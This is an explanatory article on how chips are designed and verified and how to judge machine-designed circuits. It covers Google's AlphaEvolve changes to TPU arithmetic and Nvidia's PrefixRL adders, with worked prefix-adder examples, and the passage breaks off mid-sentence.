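# Machine-designed circuits in production chips: how to judge a design that breaks engineering convention

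## How a chip is designed, checked and manufactured

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, the tiny switches that make up its logic, and the metal wires that join them. A large chip has billions of transistors, too many to draw one by one. Engineers instead describe in code what the chip should do, and software turns the description into logic gates, places the gates and lays the wires. In recent years, some of that software has used machine learning. Google and Nvidia both say that machine search found circuits or layouts that are now in production chips, and some of these look wrong to experienced designers. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, spoke of "totally bizarre designs" that were 20% or 30% better than human ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*.

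Somebody has to decide whether to send a design like that to the factory. They base the decision on a series of checks, each done at a particular stage to catch a particular kind of mistake.

### From specification to gates

*ECE 6745 Section 1*, a Cornell course exercise, uses a circuit small enough to follow through most of the design and manufacturing process. The circuit, an eight-bit registered incrementer, takes a number from 0 to 255, stores it at the tick of a clock, and outputs that number plus one. Four of these circuits connected in a row add four.

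That description is the specification, and it leaves open what the output should be when the input is 255. Cornell's version has an eight-bit output, so the result wraps round to 0. That may be what the customer wants or it may be a bug, and no later tool can determine which.

Next, engineers write the RTL (register-transfer level), a description of the chip's logic as code, usually in Verilog. It specifies what each register, or storage element, takes in at each clock tick and what logic lies between one register and the next. The incrementer needs only a few lines, which copy the input into the register on the rising edge of the clock (or store zero if the reset signal is on) and then add 1. Engineers check RTL mainly by simulating it on test inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. The Cornell tests use small, large and random values on chains of one to six stages. A second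 simulator also tracks "unknown" values, which exposes any register that the logic reads before it has been set.

People have usually written the RTL, but Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite code, has now proposed a change at this level too. OpenAI (2026) says its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process" for Jalapeño, its first in-house chip, but the announcement does not identify which parts. It also says the chip went from initial design to the factory in nine months.

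Synthesis is the automatic translation of RTL into a network of logic gates, or netlist. The gates come from a library of standard cells, each a small pre-drawn layout of one logic gate or storage element. The cells share a height and a grid for their connection points so that software can pack them into rows. The incrementer's code contains only a plus sign, and there are many ways to build an adder. In a ripple-carry adder, each column needs the carry from the column before it, as in addition on paper, so the adder uses few gates but is slow. Carry-look-ahead and parallel-prefix adders work out the carries in groups, which is faster but usually takes more gates. Synopsys Design Compiler, the synthesis program in the Cornell exercise, chooses one of these designs according to constraints such as the clock period, here one nanosecond.

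Nvidia's PrefixRL, a learning system that arranges adders, proposes designs at this stage. Nvidia also uses machine learning one level down, on the cells themselves. According to company figures that Dally gave and Tom's Hardware reported, moving a library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells to a new manufacturing process used to take eight engineers about ten months and now takes one graphics processor one night.

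After synthesis, the gates may not do what the RTL described. UMBC's lecture slides, *ASIC Design Flow*, explain that ambiguities in the description language can lead a synthesis tool to produce an incorrect netlist. The Cornell handout tells students that good designers "never trust their tools", and has them run the same tests again on the gates. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Engineers can try all 256 possible inputs of one incrementer, but a large block has far too many. For large blocks, they use equivalence checking, a mathematical proof that two circuits give the same output for every permitted input.

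### From gates to layout

A netlist doesn't specify where components go on the silicon, so layout starts with the floorplan, the arrangement of the chip's large blocks. The incrementer's floorplan involves almost no decisions. Cornell's *ECE 6745 Section 2* specifies a square outline, with cells filling 70% of it and a four-micrometre margin on each side for power wiring. Production chips are much harder to floorplan because they contain macros, which are large pre-designed blocks, such as memory arrays, that go into the layout whole. Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) wrote in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that human experts still spent weeks on the floorplan of a single block.

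Designers aim for good power, performance and area (PPA), the three usual measures of a design's quality. These trade off against one another, as the adders above show. They are also slow to measure. Goldie and Mirhoseini say one true measurement takes many hours, sometimes more than a day. The method they described, which Google later named AlphaChip, proposes positions for the macros.

Placement then assigns every standard cell to a spot in a row. Next, software builds the clock tree, a branching network that carries the clock signal to every register. Routing then draws the wires on several layers of metal. All timing figures are estimates until the wires exist and a program can calculate the resistance and capacitance of each one.

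Sign-off is the final set of checks on function, timing, power and manufacturability before production. To pass the timing check, the incrementer must finish its addition within the nanosecond between two clock ticks. When Cornell's students simulate the finished layout, it passes with a one-nanosecond clock but fails at 0.3 nanoseconds, because the adder has not settled when the next register takes its value. Static timing analysis checks timing without test inputs by adding up the delays along each path. Manufacturing variation and voltage drops can slow transistors, so engineers repeat the analysis at several "corners", each a combination of process, voltage and temperature. The course uses only an average corner, which would not be enough for a product.

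Two more checks are run on the drawn layout. A design-rule check compares it with the foundry's geometric limits, such as the minimum wire width and the minimum gap between wires. A layout-versus-schematic check extracts the circuit from the drawn shapes and compares it with the netlist. Cornell's *ECE 6745 Lab 7* runs both checks on a four-bit ripple-carry adder, a circuit similar to the incrementer.

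Each check compares one description with another: RTL with tests, netlist with RTL, layout with netlist, and layout with factory rules. A mistake in the specification, or one in the RTL that the tests miss, can therefore reach the final layout without failing any check.

### Tape-out and the price of a late mistake

Tape-out is the release of a finished design to the factory. The factory makes a set of masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer of the chip, and uses them to process silicon wafers. Months later the first chips come back. Engineers power them up, apply test inputs, and run real software at full speed for the first time.

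A wrong gate is built into every copy of a chip and can't be corrected with a same-day update, as many software mistakes can. Software can sometimes work around the fault. Otherwise the company must correct the design, pay for new masks and wait for new wafers, which the industry calls a respin. A typical tape-out, in which a finished design is sent for manufacture, costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months to produce a chip, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year*, which relays a Reuters report. A respin can cost less because it may need new masks for only some of the layers, but the delays add up. Intel first powered on its Ice Lake server chip in December 2018, needed many further spins to make it fully functional, and launched it in April 2021, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm.

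A more recent example is Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 generation of AI processors. Nvidia disclosed in a filing to investors, *Form 8-K* (2024), that it had changed a Blackwell mask to improve yield, the share of chips that work. Its gross margin fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in a quarter, which it attributed mainly to provisions for low-yielding Blackwell material and to a larger share of new products. On revenue of $30.0 billion, that 3.3-point fall comes to about $1 billion, though the filing does not divide the sum between the two causes. Fortune (2024) noted that shipments kept to the announced schedule, but only at its late end.

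Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts on a call that the new mask needed "no functional changes", according to CRN's *Nvidia*, an account of the call. If so, the logic was already correct, and even a perfect proof that it worked would not have prevented the loss.

Chips also commonly need an expensive second attempt, called a respin. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey by a large vendor of design software, only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. The long-run figure had been around 30%, according to Siemens' Harry Foster in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, but figures from before 2024 are a weaker comparison because the survey changed how it recruited participants that year. The 2026 survey had 320 respondents for custom-chip projects.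 It also leans towards difficult chips, as Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports particularly strong participation from processor and AI-accelerator projects. Foster declines to name a single cause for the low success rate. Logic errors remain a major reason for respins, but respondents also blamed firmware, power, clocking and timing. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail when their parts interact under real working conditions, even though the individual blocks are correct and the formal proofs pass.

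These figures cover chips in general and don't report machine-made designs separately. They still give a team reviewing an unusual circuit a baseline, since they show that most designs that passed review needed another try.

### What is new when a learned system proposes the design

Engineers have not read most of the gates in their chips for a long time. OpenROAD, a free set of conventional design programs, goes from RTL to finished layout within 24 hours with no human in the loop. Its developers count more than 600 tape-outs, most or all of them in older manufacturing processes. One of its test circuits, which only finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, has 368 cells. An engineer could trace that many with some patience, but nobody does so for a block with millions of cells or asks why a placement program put a particular gate in a particular row.

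Engineers trust conventional tools partly because of how they work. A synthesis program rewrites logic using rules that people wrote, and each rule is supposed to leave the circuit's function unchanged. The resulting adder may be unfamiliar to the engineer, but it normally belongs to a family that somebody has studied. Engineers also trust these programs because they have been used in many tape-outs and users have reported their faults. The contrast with machine-designed circuits is less sharp for placement, where conventional programs also move components around to lower a numerical score, and there is no other reason for the resulting layout.

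A learned system can change this in two ways. It may produce structures outside the studied families, where the usual estimates of delay and power have been tested less against real silicon. It may also enter the process at a different point. If it alters only the netlist, the RTL can still serve as the reference for the equivalence check, but if it alters the RTL, the reviewer has to find an older version or an independent description of the function to compare the new RTL with.

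Learned designs sometimes follow convention, though. Goldie and Mirhoseini found that their placement system learned by itself to put the macros near the edges of the chip and leave the middle open for the standard cells, as human designers often do.

### Conventions, and two ways of accepting a design

In chip design, "convention" can mean several things. One is a familiar circuit structure, such as the ripple-carry adder. Engineers recognise it in a schematic, and textbooks describe its strengths and weaknesses.

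A convention can be a layout habit, such as pushing macros to the edges, lining them up, or avoiding notches, the narrow gaps between blocks where wires are hard to fit. These habits have reasons but also limits. According to *Hier-RTLMP* (2023), which presents an automatic macro placer, an earlier program by the same group forced macros to the edges to keep routing easy, but the quality of the result suffered badly on designs with hundreds of macros.

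Convention can also mean a rule of safe practice, such as driving all storage from a common clock. Every register in the incrementer uses the same clock signal, so timing analysis only has to check whether each addition finishes between one tick and the next. If a gate's output clocked one register instead, that register's tick would shift with the gate's delay, and the register might store a value while its input was still changing. Such a circuit can pass a test that ignores delays and then fail when heat changes them.

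Reviewers can accept a design that departs from any of these in two ways. Metric-based acceptance means accepting it because it passes the checks and scores better, whatever it looks like. Convention-based review means accepting it because engineers recognise its structure as known good practice. Given a strange adder inside the incrementer, a metric-based reviewer would ask for the equivalence proof, the timing report and the PPA figures, while a convention-based reviewer would ask which known adder it is and want an explanation if it matched none.

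A team can apply both, as *MAGE* (2026) explicitly does. It uses AI agents to refine macro placements for implementation quality, with routed wire length as a stand-in during the search, and for resemblance to the work of human experts. A known weakness of the resemblance score is that some legal placements by experts would do poorly on it, for instance where the available area is not a rectangle and the leftover free space cannot be one either.

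## Establishing what the machine changed: AlphaEvolve's circuits in Google's TPU

However a team decides whether to accept a design, it first has to know what the machine changed. Google has made two public claims about circuits that AlphaEvolve contributed to its AI chips, one with some technical detail and the other with almost none.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve comes from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. The white paper that introduced the system, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), describes a loop in which language models edit code, an evaluator scores each edited version, and the better versions are edited further. The method only suits problems where a computer can grade the answer.

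An engineer starts the search by supplying a working program and an evaluator, and marks which parts of the program AlphaEvolve may edit. The evaluator is a function that scores each candidate program with one or more numbers, which AlphaEvolve tries to maximise. If the program were the Verilog for the eight-bit incrementer, the engineer could mark the addition as editable and leave the register, clock, input and output fixed. The evaluator might test each candidate, synthesise it, and return the negative of its area, so that smaller circuits score higher.

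In each round, AlphaEvolve picks one program from its database as the parent and a few others as inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt. A language model returns an edit, usually a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator on the result. The 2025 version used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many candidates and a more capable one for occasional better suggestions. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate, and engineers can arrange the tests in stages to eliminate weak candidates early.

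Only top-ranked correct programs go back into the database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data. The ranking also considers variety, for instance in code length and complexity, so that the search doesn't settle too early on small variations of one program. To test how much the database contributes, Novikov and colleagues ran the search without it, giving the language model the same initial program every time. Results were worse on both problems they tried, though both were mathematical problems that didn't involve circuits.

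The user typically writes the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, and so also decides what counts as correct. This matters a great deal for circuits because leaving out something necessary is an easy way to save area. If the evaluator for the incrementer tested only inputs below 127, a candidate with its top output bit fixed at zero would pass every test and, being smaller, would beat the correct circuit. A search through hundreds or thousands of candidates has a good chance of finding a gap like that.

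A circuit's appearance therefore doesn't affect its score in AlphaEvolve unless an engineer adds it to the evaluator. Engineers can do this by having a separate language model grade qualities that are hard to capture in a formula, such as simplicity. Google hasn't said whether its engineers did this for the TPU.

### The 2025 circuit

The TPU, or Tensor Processing Unit, is Google's AI chip. It does most of its arithmetic in a matrix multiply unit, a grid of multipliers and adders. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a history by Google engineers, gives the size of each grid as 128 by 128 in TPU v2, from 2017. Ironwood, the 2025 generation, has four grids of 256 by 256, or 262,144 positions per chip. A full Ironwood supercomputer has 9,216 chips, so a circuit that appeared once at every position would appear about 2.4 billion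 times.

At that scale, saving a few gates could be worthwhile, and a mistake could spoil a large share of the machine's work. AlphaEvolve edited a circuit somewhere inside the matrix multiply unit, but Novikov and colleagues don't say how often that circuit appears there.

Google gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised. The aim was to reduce area and power while preserving the circuit's "core functionality". AlphaEvolve found "a simple code rewrite that removed unnecessary bits", meaning bits the circuit could lose without changing its results. TPU designers validated the change, and Google integrated it into an upcoming TPU.

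Novikov and colleagues report that synthesis tools had independently caught the same improvement. If the synthesis program was going to remove those bits anyway, the finished gates may have been much the same without AlphaEvolve, and the chip may have saved little or no area or power. On their account, the change still demonstrates that AlphaEvolve can improve the source code itself, early in the design process. The agreement with a conventional tool also offers some reassurance that the simplification is correct.

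Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the white paper, repeats the claim about unnecessary bits but does not mention the synthesis tools. A reader of the announcement alone would reasonably conclude that AlphaEvolve had found a saving Google would otherwise have missed.

### The 2026 circuit

A year later, Google made a stronger claim but gave less detail. In Google DeepMind's 7 May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, said the system had proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon of next-generation TPUs. The update also describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for optimising TPU designs.

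| | Novikov and colleagues, May 2025 | Jeff Dean, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An already optimised Verilog circuit | Not stated |
| Change | Removal of unnecessary bits | Not stated |
| Size of the gain | Not stated | Not stated |
| Checks | Unnamed "robust verification methods" and validation by TPU designers | Not stated |
| Did ordinary tools find it too? | Yes | Not stated |
| Destination | An upcoming TPU | Next-generation TPUs |

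Dean may have been talking about the same circuit, though if so, it is much less strange than he made it sound. His statement that AlphaEvolve "began optimizing the lowest levels of hardware" would fit the 2025 rewrite, which Novikov and colleagues called Gemini's first direct contribution to TPU arithmetic circuits. But "counterintuitive" is an odd word for a simple rewrite that synthesis tools also found, and Google's engineers had had another year to use the system. He may therefore have meant a different circuit, about which the public knows almost nothing.

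It's also unclear which chip Dean meant. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) had described two new chips, TPU 8t and TPU 8i, on 22 April, about two weeks before his statement. "Next-generation" could refer to those or to their successors. In November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more chips in Google's eighth generation.

Google's other accounts of its chips don't settle the matter. *Our eighth generation TPUs* credits Google DeepMind as a design partner, but in connection with AI workloads and model architectures rather than circuits. Gupta and Mugazambi discuss the matrix multiply unit, including its new support for four-bit numbers, without mentioning AlphaEvolve. Jouppi and colleagues don't mention AlphaEvolve either, even though one of them, Sridhar Lakshmanamurthy, is among the people Google DeepMind thanked in the 2025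 announcement. We can infer little from these omissions, because articles about a chip's overall architecture rarely describe a single arithmetic circuit, and the history by Jouppi and colleagues stops at Ironwood. Google does not appear to have published the circuit since, although its engineers may have said more in conference talks.

Google has disclosed more about AlphaEvolve's work on software than about its TPU circuit. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources. They tested the rule on data that the search had not used, then confirmed the gain across the working fleet. They also report a 32% speed-up for FlashAttention, a routine used in language models. They compared every edit with the original code on random inputs during the search, and human experts then confirmed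 that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. They also published their new matrix multiplication algorithms, so any mathematician can check them. Google gave outsiders no comparable figure or method to assess for the TPU circuit, perhaps because of trade secrecy.

### What a reviewer needs to find out

A reviewer at Google who had to approve one of these designs would have access to what the company hasn't published, and would probably want to start by identifying which level of the design the machine changed. In 2025 it changed the RTL, so checking the gates against the new RTL would not show whether the rewrite had broken the arithmetic.

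Engineers can check the 2025 circuit against the original Verilog, but they still have to agree on which inputs count. In their abstract, Novikov and colleagues call the new circuit "functionally equivalent", which suggests a complete match, whereas "core functionality" could mean that some behaviour outside normal use was allowed to differ. The difference in wording may be accidental, but a reviewer should ask which is meant. Dean's circuit could be harder to check, because if AlphaEvolve designed it from scratch, there may be no earlier version. The reviewer would then have to compare it with a written specification or a separate software model of the arithmetic.

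The size of the change determines how much earlier work still applies. When an edit removes a few bits inside one block and leaves its connections and clocking unchanged, an engineer can read the whole edit and rerun the old tests. A new multiplier arrangement would also need fresh estimates of delay and power, and probably new tests for whatever is unusual about it. The reviewer should also weigh the change against the gain. A 10% cut in the area of a circuit with thousands of copies could justify weeks of extra checking, but a saving that synthesis would make anyway probably could not.

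TPU designers validated the 2025 change, and they were well placed to do so because they knew the circuit and the chip around it. Google hasn't named them or said whether they relied on a mathematical proof, simulation, or reading the code. The only named person vouching for the 2026 circuit is Dean, a senior executive quoted on a promotional page. He is in a position to know the facts, but his statement doesn't include any that an engineer could check.

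Outside researchers were cautious about AlphaEvolve from the start. Huan Sun of Ohio State University advised taking the results "with a grain of salt" until a broader community had tested such systems, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. Simon Frieder of the University of Oxford preferred to wait for an open-source version. Developers have since built several similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* lists among AlphaEvolve's successors. Outsiders can use these systems to try the method, but not to determine whether a particular circuit in a TPU is correct or efficient.

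### What deployment proves

The best evidence for both circuits is that Google put them into its chips. Google runs TPUs in its own data centres, so it would bear much of the cost of a faulty circuit. Its decision to go ahead shows that somebody with access to the full design judged the checks sufficient. An outsider should give that judgement some weight, but it is only indirect evidence about the circuits. In May 2025 the chip was still "upcoming", and neither statement reports any measurement from finished silicon.

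Deployment is much weaker evidence that a machine-made circuit is better than the one it replaced. To show an improvement, Google would have to compare both versions after the same synthesis and layout process, with the same clock speed and manufacturing technology. The 2025 rewrite went into a TPU even though ordinary tools had found the same saving. Designers may accept a change because it is correct and does no harm, even if it doesn't make the chip noticeably better.

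It is also little help in judging how far to trust the next proposal. Google has disclosed one or two circuits that its designers accepted, but not how many they rejected. Accepting most of what AlphaEvolve proposed would be impressive, but if they threw out hundreds of faulty designs to find one good one, the credit for the chip's correctness would belong mainly to the people and tools that caught the faults.

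A circuit that works in a TPU may also be unsafe in another chip. Google writes the compiler, the program that turns AI code into TPU instructions, and Jouppi and colleagues point out that TPUs, unlike ordinary processors, don't have to run programs compiled for earlier generations. Google's engineers therefore have unusual control over which values reach the arithmetic circuits. If a bit was unnecessary only because the surrounding circuits never produce values that need it, another company could get wrong answers by copying the circuit into a chip where those values do occur. Google hasn't said whether its rewrite depends on such a restriction.

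The consequences of failure also differ. Jouppi and colleagues describe training jobs that save their progress and restart after a fault, and optical switches that let operators bypass broken machines. These measures help when a single chip breaks but would do little about a design error present in every chip. Even in data centres, such an error would no longer affect only Google. Vahdat says TPUs have nearly 100 customers, and that customers can now install the chips in their own buildings.

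## Limiting the search to correct circuits: NVIDIA's machine-designed adders

AlphaEvolve can produce incorrect circuits, so Google needs tests and reviewers to catch them. Nvidia set up PrefixRL, its learning system for arranging adders, so that every adder it can produce gives correct sums. Engineers call this kind of search correct by construction. This is possible because carries follow a rule that takes only a few lines of algebra to verify.

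### Why the grouping doesn't change the answer

Write two binary numbers one above the other and number the columns from 0, starting at the right. The adder first computes two signals from the bits a and b in each column:

g = a AND b

p = a XOR b

The signal g ("generate") is 1 when both bits are 1, so the column sends a carry to the left whether or not it receives one from the right. The signal p ("propagate") is 1 when exactly one bit is 1, so the column sends a carry only if it receives one. A column with two 0s never sends a carry, even if it receives one.

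Each digit of the sum is p XOR the incoming carry, so only the carries remain to be worked out. Where a ripple-carry adder passes the carry along one column at a time, a prefix adder treats neighbouring columns as a single block with its own g and p. Suppose that a block with signals (g, p) stands directly to the left of a block with signals (g′, p′). Together they generate a carry if the left block generates one, or if the right block generates one and the left block propagates it. They propagate a carry only if both blocks do. As a formula:

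(g, p) ∘ (g′, p′) = (g OR (p AND g′), p AND p′)

This operator is associative, meaning that it doesn't matter which neighbours the adder combines first. Take three blocks, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, and write AND as multiplication. Combining blocks 1 and 2 first gives (g₁ OR p₁g₂, p₁p₂), and bringing in block 3 then gives:

(g₁ OR p₁g₂ OR p₁p₂g₃, p₁p₂p₃)

Combining blocks 2 and 3 first gives (g₂ OR p₂g₃, p₂p₃), and combining block 1 with that result gives (g₁ OR p₁(g₂ OR p₂g₃), p₁p₂p₃). Expanding the inner bracket produces the same expression as before. The left-to-right order of the blocks matters, so an adder can regroup its columns but can't swap them.

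Engineers draw the grouping as a prefix graph, with one node for each use of the operator. A node labelled 5:3 covers columns 5 down to 3. In *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022), a legal graph must include each individual column and every block that runs down to column 0, because those blocks supply the carries. Each block of more than one column must combine two adjacent, non-overlapping blocks already in the graph, as 5:3 combines column 5 and block 4:3.

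Every legal graph therefore adds correctly. The single columns have the right signals, and joining two correct neighbours gives a correct larger block, so the blocks that run down to column 0 have the right carries. A reviewer can check the graph instead of trying all 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs to a 64-bit adder. *PrefixAgent* (Zuo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that checks legality by looking up each node's parents, the two blocks it combines. The check takes milliseconds for adders of up to 64 bits.

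The same reasoning applies to several other circuits, including Cornell's incrementer. When adding 1, a carry moves past a column only if that column and every column to its right contain 1s, so the operator reduces to AND.

### Five ways to add eight bits

The grouping does change the adder's speed and size. The table compares five eight-bit adders, four textbook designs and an irregular one. Depth is the largest number of nodes a signal passes through in sequence, and fan-out is the largest number of nodes a single column or node feeds.

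| Graph | Operator nodes | Depth | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Sklansky | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Brent-Kung | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Kogge-Stone | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Irregular example | 10 | 4 | 3 |

Sklansky's 1960 design works out the left and right halves separately and then joins them, so block 3:0 has to feed all four carries to its left. Kogge-Stone (1973) computes extra blocks to share that load. Brent-Kung (1982) combines columns into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and fills in the missing carries afterwards. Its eight-bit version has a depth of four, since no path goes through more than four nodes, but textbooks often give the depth as five because they draw it in five rows.

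The irregular example splits the columns into uneven groups of two, one, three and two, starting from the right. These are its nodes in order of depth:

- Depth 1: 1:0, 4:3 and 7:6
- Depth 2: 2:0 (column 2 with 1:0) and 5:3 (column 5 with 4:3)
- Depth 3: 3:0, 4:0 and 5:0, which join column 3, block 4:3 and block 5:3 to 2:0
- Depth 4: 6:0 and 7:0, which join column 6 and block 7:6 to 5:0

Adding 45 and 23, or 00101101 and 00010111 in binary, checks one of its carries. Columns 0 and 2 each contain two 1s, so their signals are (1, 0). Columns 1, 3, 4 and 5 each contain a single 1, so theirs are (0, 1). On the left, 4:3 is (0, 1) ∘ (0, 1) = (0, 1), and adding column 5 leaves 5:3 at (0, 1). On the right, 1:0 is (0, 1) ∘ (1, 0) = (1, 0), and 2:0 is (1, 0) ∘ (1, 0) = (1, 0). Joining the two sides gives 5:0 = (0, 1) ∘ (1, 0) = (1, 0), so a carry leaves column 5. Column 6 contains two 0s, so its sum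 digit is 0 XOR 1 = 1. That digit is worth 64, which matches the correct answer, 68 = 64 + 4.

This irregular eight-bit adder has no name, but it uses one node fewer than Brent-Kung at the same depth and fan-out. According to a theorem that Zuo and colleagues cite, an adder has the best possible balance of nodes and depth when the two add up to 2n − 2, where n is the number of bits. For eight bits that is 14, which this adder reaches, while Brent-Kung's total is 15. A reviewer who insisted on a recognised structure would still reject the adder, but could instead accept it because its operator and legality rules have been known to engineers for decades.

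Node count and depth only roughly predict how the finished circuit will perform. *From Generation to Discovery* (Jayasuriya, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) compares several 32-bit adders using the same placement and timing analysis. Sklansky and Kogge-Stone both have a depth of 5, but Sklansky took 0.406 nanoseconds and Kogge-Stone 0.362. A machine-designed adder with a depth of 6 was faster, at 0.342 nanoseconds, and had fewer nodes than either. Gates that drive many others are slower, and synthesis can compensate by enlarging or copying them, so the best graph is hard to identify without building the circuit.

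### How PrefixRL searches

PrefixRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Roy and colleagues represent an adder as a grid with one square for each possible block. The squares for the inputs and the carries are always filled, which leaves 21 optional squares for an 8-bit adder and 465 for a 32-bit adder. The 32-bit grid has up to 2⁴⁶⁵ patterns, though many are illegal.

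Each run starts from either a ripple or a Sklansky graph, and PrefixRL adds or removes one node at a time. A repair step then makes the graph legal again. Suppose PrefixRL adds node 7:4 to the eight-bit ripple graph. That node needs column 7, which is always present, and block 6:4, which is missing. The repair step adds 6:4 and then 5:4, which 6:4 needs. Blocks 5:0, 6:0 and 7:0 can now be formed by joining the new blocks to 3:0, so the carry no longer has to cross every column in turn. This move and its repair take the graph from 7 nodes and depth 7 to 10 nodes and depth 4.

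PrefixRL is more restricted when removing blocks. It can't delete a block that another node uses as its right-hand half, because the repair step would add it back.

Next, a circuit generator turns the repaired graph into gates. OpenPhySyn, a free physical synthesis program, then resizes gates, copies overloaded ones and inserts buffers to strengthen signals. Roy and colleagues run the program at four delay targets and draw a curve through the results to estimate how much area the adder needs at any delay. The reward is how much the move reduced area and how much it reduced delay.

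A neural network learns to predict the total future reward of every possible move, with separate predictions for area and delay. The predictions include later rewards because a node that makes the adder larger now may allow a better arrangement several moves later. A weight sets the importance of speed relative to area. Roy and colleagues used 15 values of this weight, which produced adders ranging from small and slow to large and fast.

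PrefixRL doesn't have to learn how to add, and it spends no time synthesising circuits that don't add correctly. It still needs a lot of computing, because synthesis takes about 36 seconds for each 64-bit graph. Roy and colleagues report that 500,000 steps took about five days with many machines working in parallel, and would have taken about 44 days otherwise. Nvidia's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports over 32,000 GPU hours of training for the 64-bit case. Five days on the 14 GPUs that Roy and colleagues list is only about 1,700 GPU hours, so the larger figure probably covers many training runs.

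### What the gains amount to

Roy and colleagues compared their adders with the textbook designs and with adders from earlier search programs. For every 32-bit adder in the comparison, PrefixRL produced one that was at least as good in both area and delay. Its 32-bit adders usually saved 2% to 8% of the area at the same delay, with a maximum of 16.0% at one demanding speed. Its 64-bit adders typically saved 12% to 20%, with a maximum of 30.2%.

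Those figures come from free software and an open 45-nanometre cell library. As a harder test, Roy and colleagues synthesised seven of the adders with a commercial tool in an industrial 8-nanometre library. The PrefixRL adders were smaller and faster than the tool's own adders except at the tightest delay target, where the tool's adders were better. A team that needed the fastest possible adder would have had no reason to switch. However, nobody had trained PrefixRL on the industrial library, and doing so might have improved the result.

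The team also tried replacing synthesis with a quick formula based on node counts and fan-out. Measured by that formula, adders from agents trained this way used 11.7% less area than an earlier program's at the shortest delay. After real synthesis, however, Sklansky's 1960 design could beat them on both speed and area, so limiting the search to correct circuits did not make up for an inaccurate score.

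PrefixRL also did not optimize for power separately, because simulating power would have taken too much computation, although Nvidia found that power closely followed area in these circuits. It assumed that all input bits arrive at the same time, but in many real circuits some bits arrive late, and the best grouping depends on which ones.

Nvidia later reported that a 64-bit PrefixRL adder used 25% less area than an equally fast one from a "state-of-the-art" commercial tool, which it didn't name. It also said that its Hopper processors, introduced in 2022, contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. An instance is a copy, so there could be far fewer distinct designs. Nvidia hasn't published the number of distinct designs or how much area the circuits saved in Hopper.

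A rough estimate suggests that the direct saving in area was tiny. Nvidia's post shows one PrefixRL adder with an area of 31.4 square micrometres. If all 13,000 circuits were that size, they would cover about 0.4 square millimetres of a chip of several hundred square millimetres. Small adders could still be worthwhile if they helped the surrounding logic run faster or use less power, but that would need to be measured separately.

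Dally was talking about these adders when he described bizarre designs that beat human ones by 20% or 30%, at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. In the passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on*, he didn't say what the percentages measured, but he had just explained that the aim was an adder that "barely meets timing" and is as small and low in power as possible.

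That aim helps explain why the designs look odd. A textbook adder follows one pattern across its full width, even where signals arrive earlier than needed. PrefixRL can remove nodes there and keep the fast paths where the adder needs them. Dally's percentages fit Nvidia's best published 64-bit results, but the 25% figure compares PrefixRL with a design tool, not human work. Most of the 32-bit gains were much smaller. The results therefore don't justify expecting gains of 20% or 30% from every adder, let alone from a whole chip.

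### How much of the credit belongs to PrefixRL

Several later methods have matched or beaten PrefixRL, usually when their own developers ran the comparison. The first, Nvidia's *CircuitVAE* (Song, Swope and colleagues, 2024), trains a network to turn each graph into a list of numbers, then searches among those numbers for designs with a low predicted combination of area and delay. The researchers gave each method fewer than 70,000 simulations to design 64-bit adders. When they weighted area and delay fairly evenly, CircuitVAE's best adder was typically 12% smaller than PrefixRL's and slightly faster. CircuitVAE usually needed less than half as many simulations to match PrefixRL's best.

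A genetic algorithm, which randomly alters and recombines good designs, also achieved a better overall score than PrefixRL at all three weightings that Song and colleagues tested. Roy and colleagues had trained their 64-bit agents for many more steps, so PrefixRL might have caught up with more training. Still, a fairly simple search can do well when every candidate is a working adder.

Jayasuriya and colleagues found something similar with a method that partly scrambles a good graph and has a neural network restore it in a new form. When they replaced the network's changes with random ones, the fastest adder they found was slightly faster, at 0.312 nanoseconds instead of 0.320. The network produced more variety, with 22 adders worth keeping compared with 8 from random changes. The best adder from their full search was 17% faster and 18% smaller than Kogge-Stone. They did not test it against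 PrefixRL.

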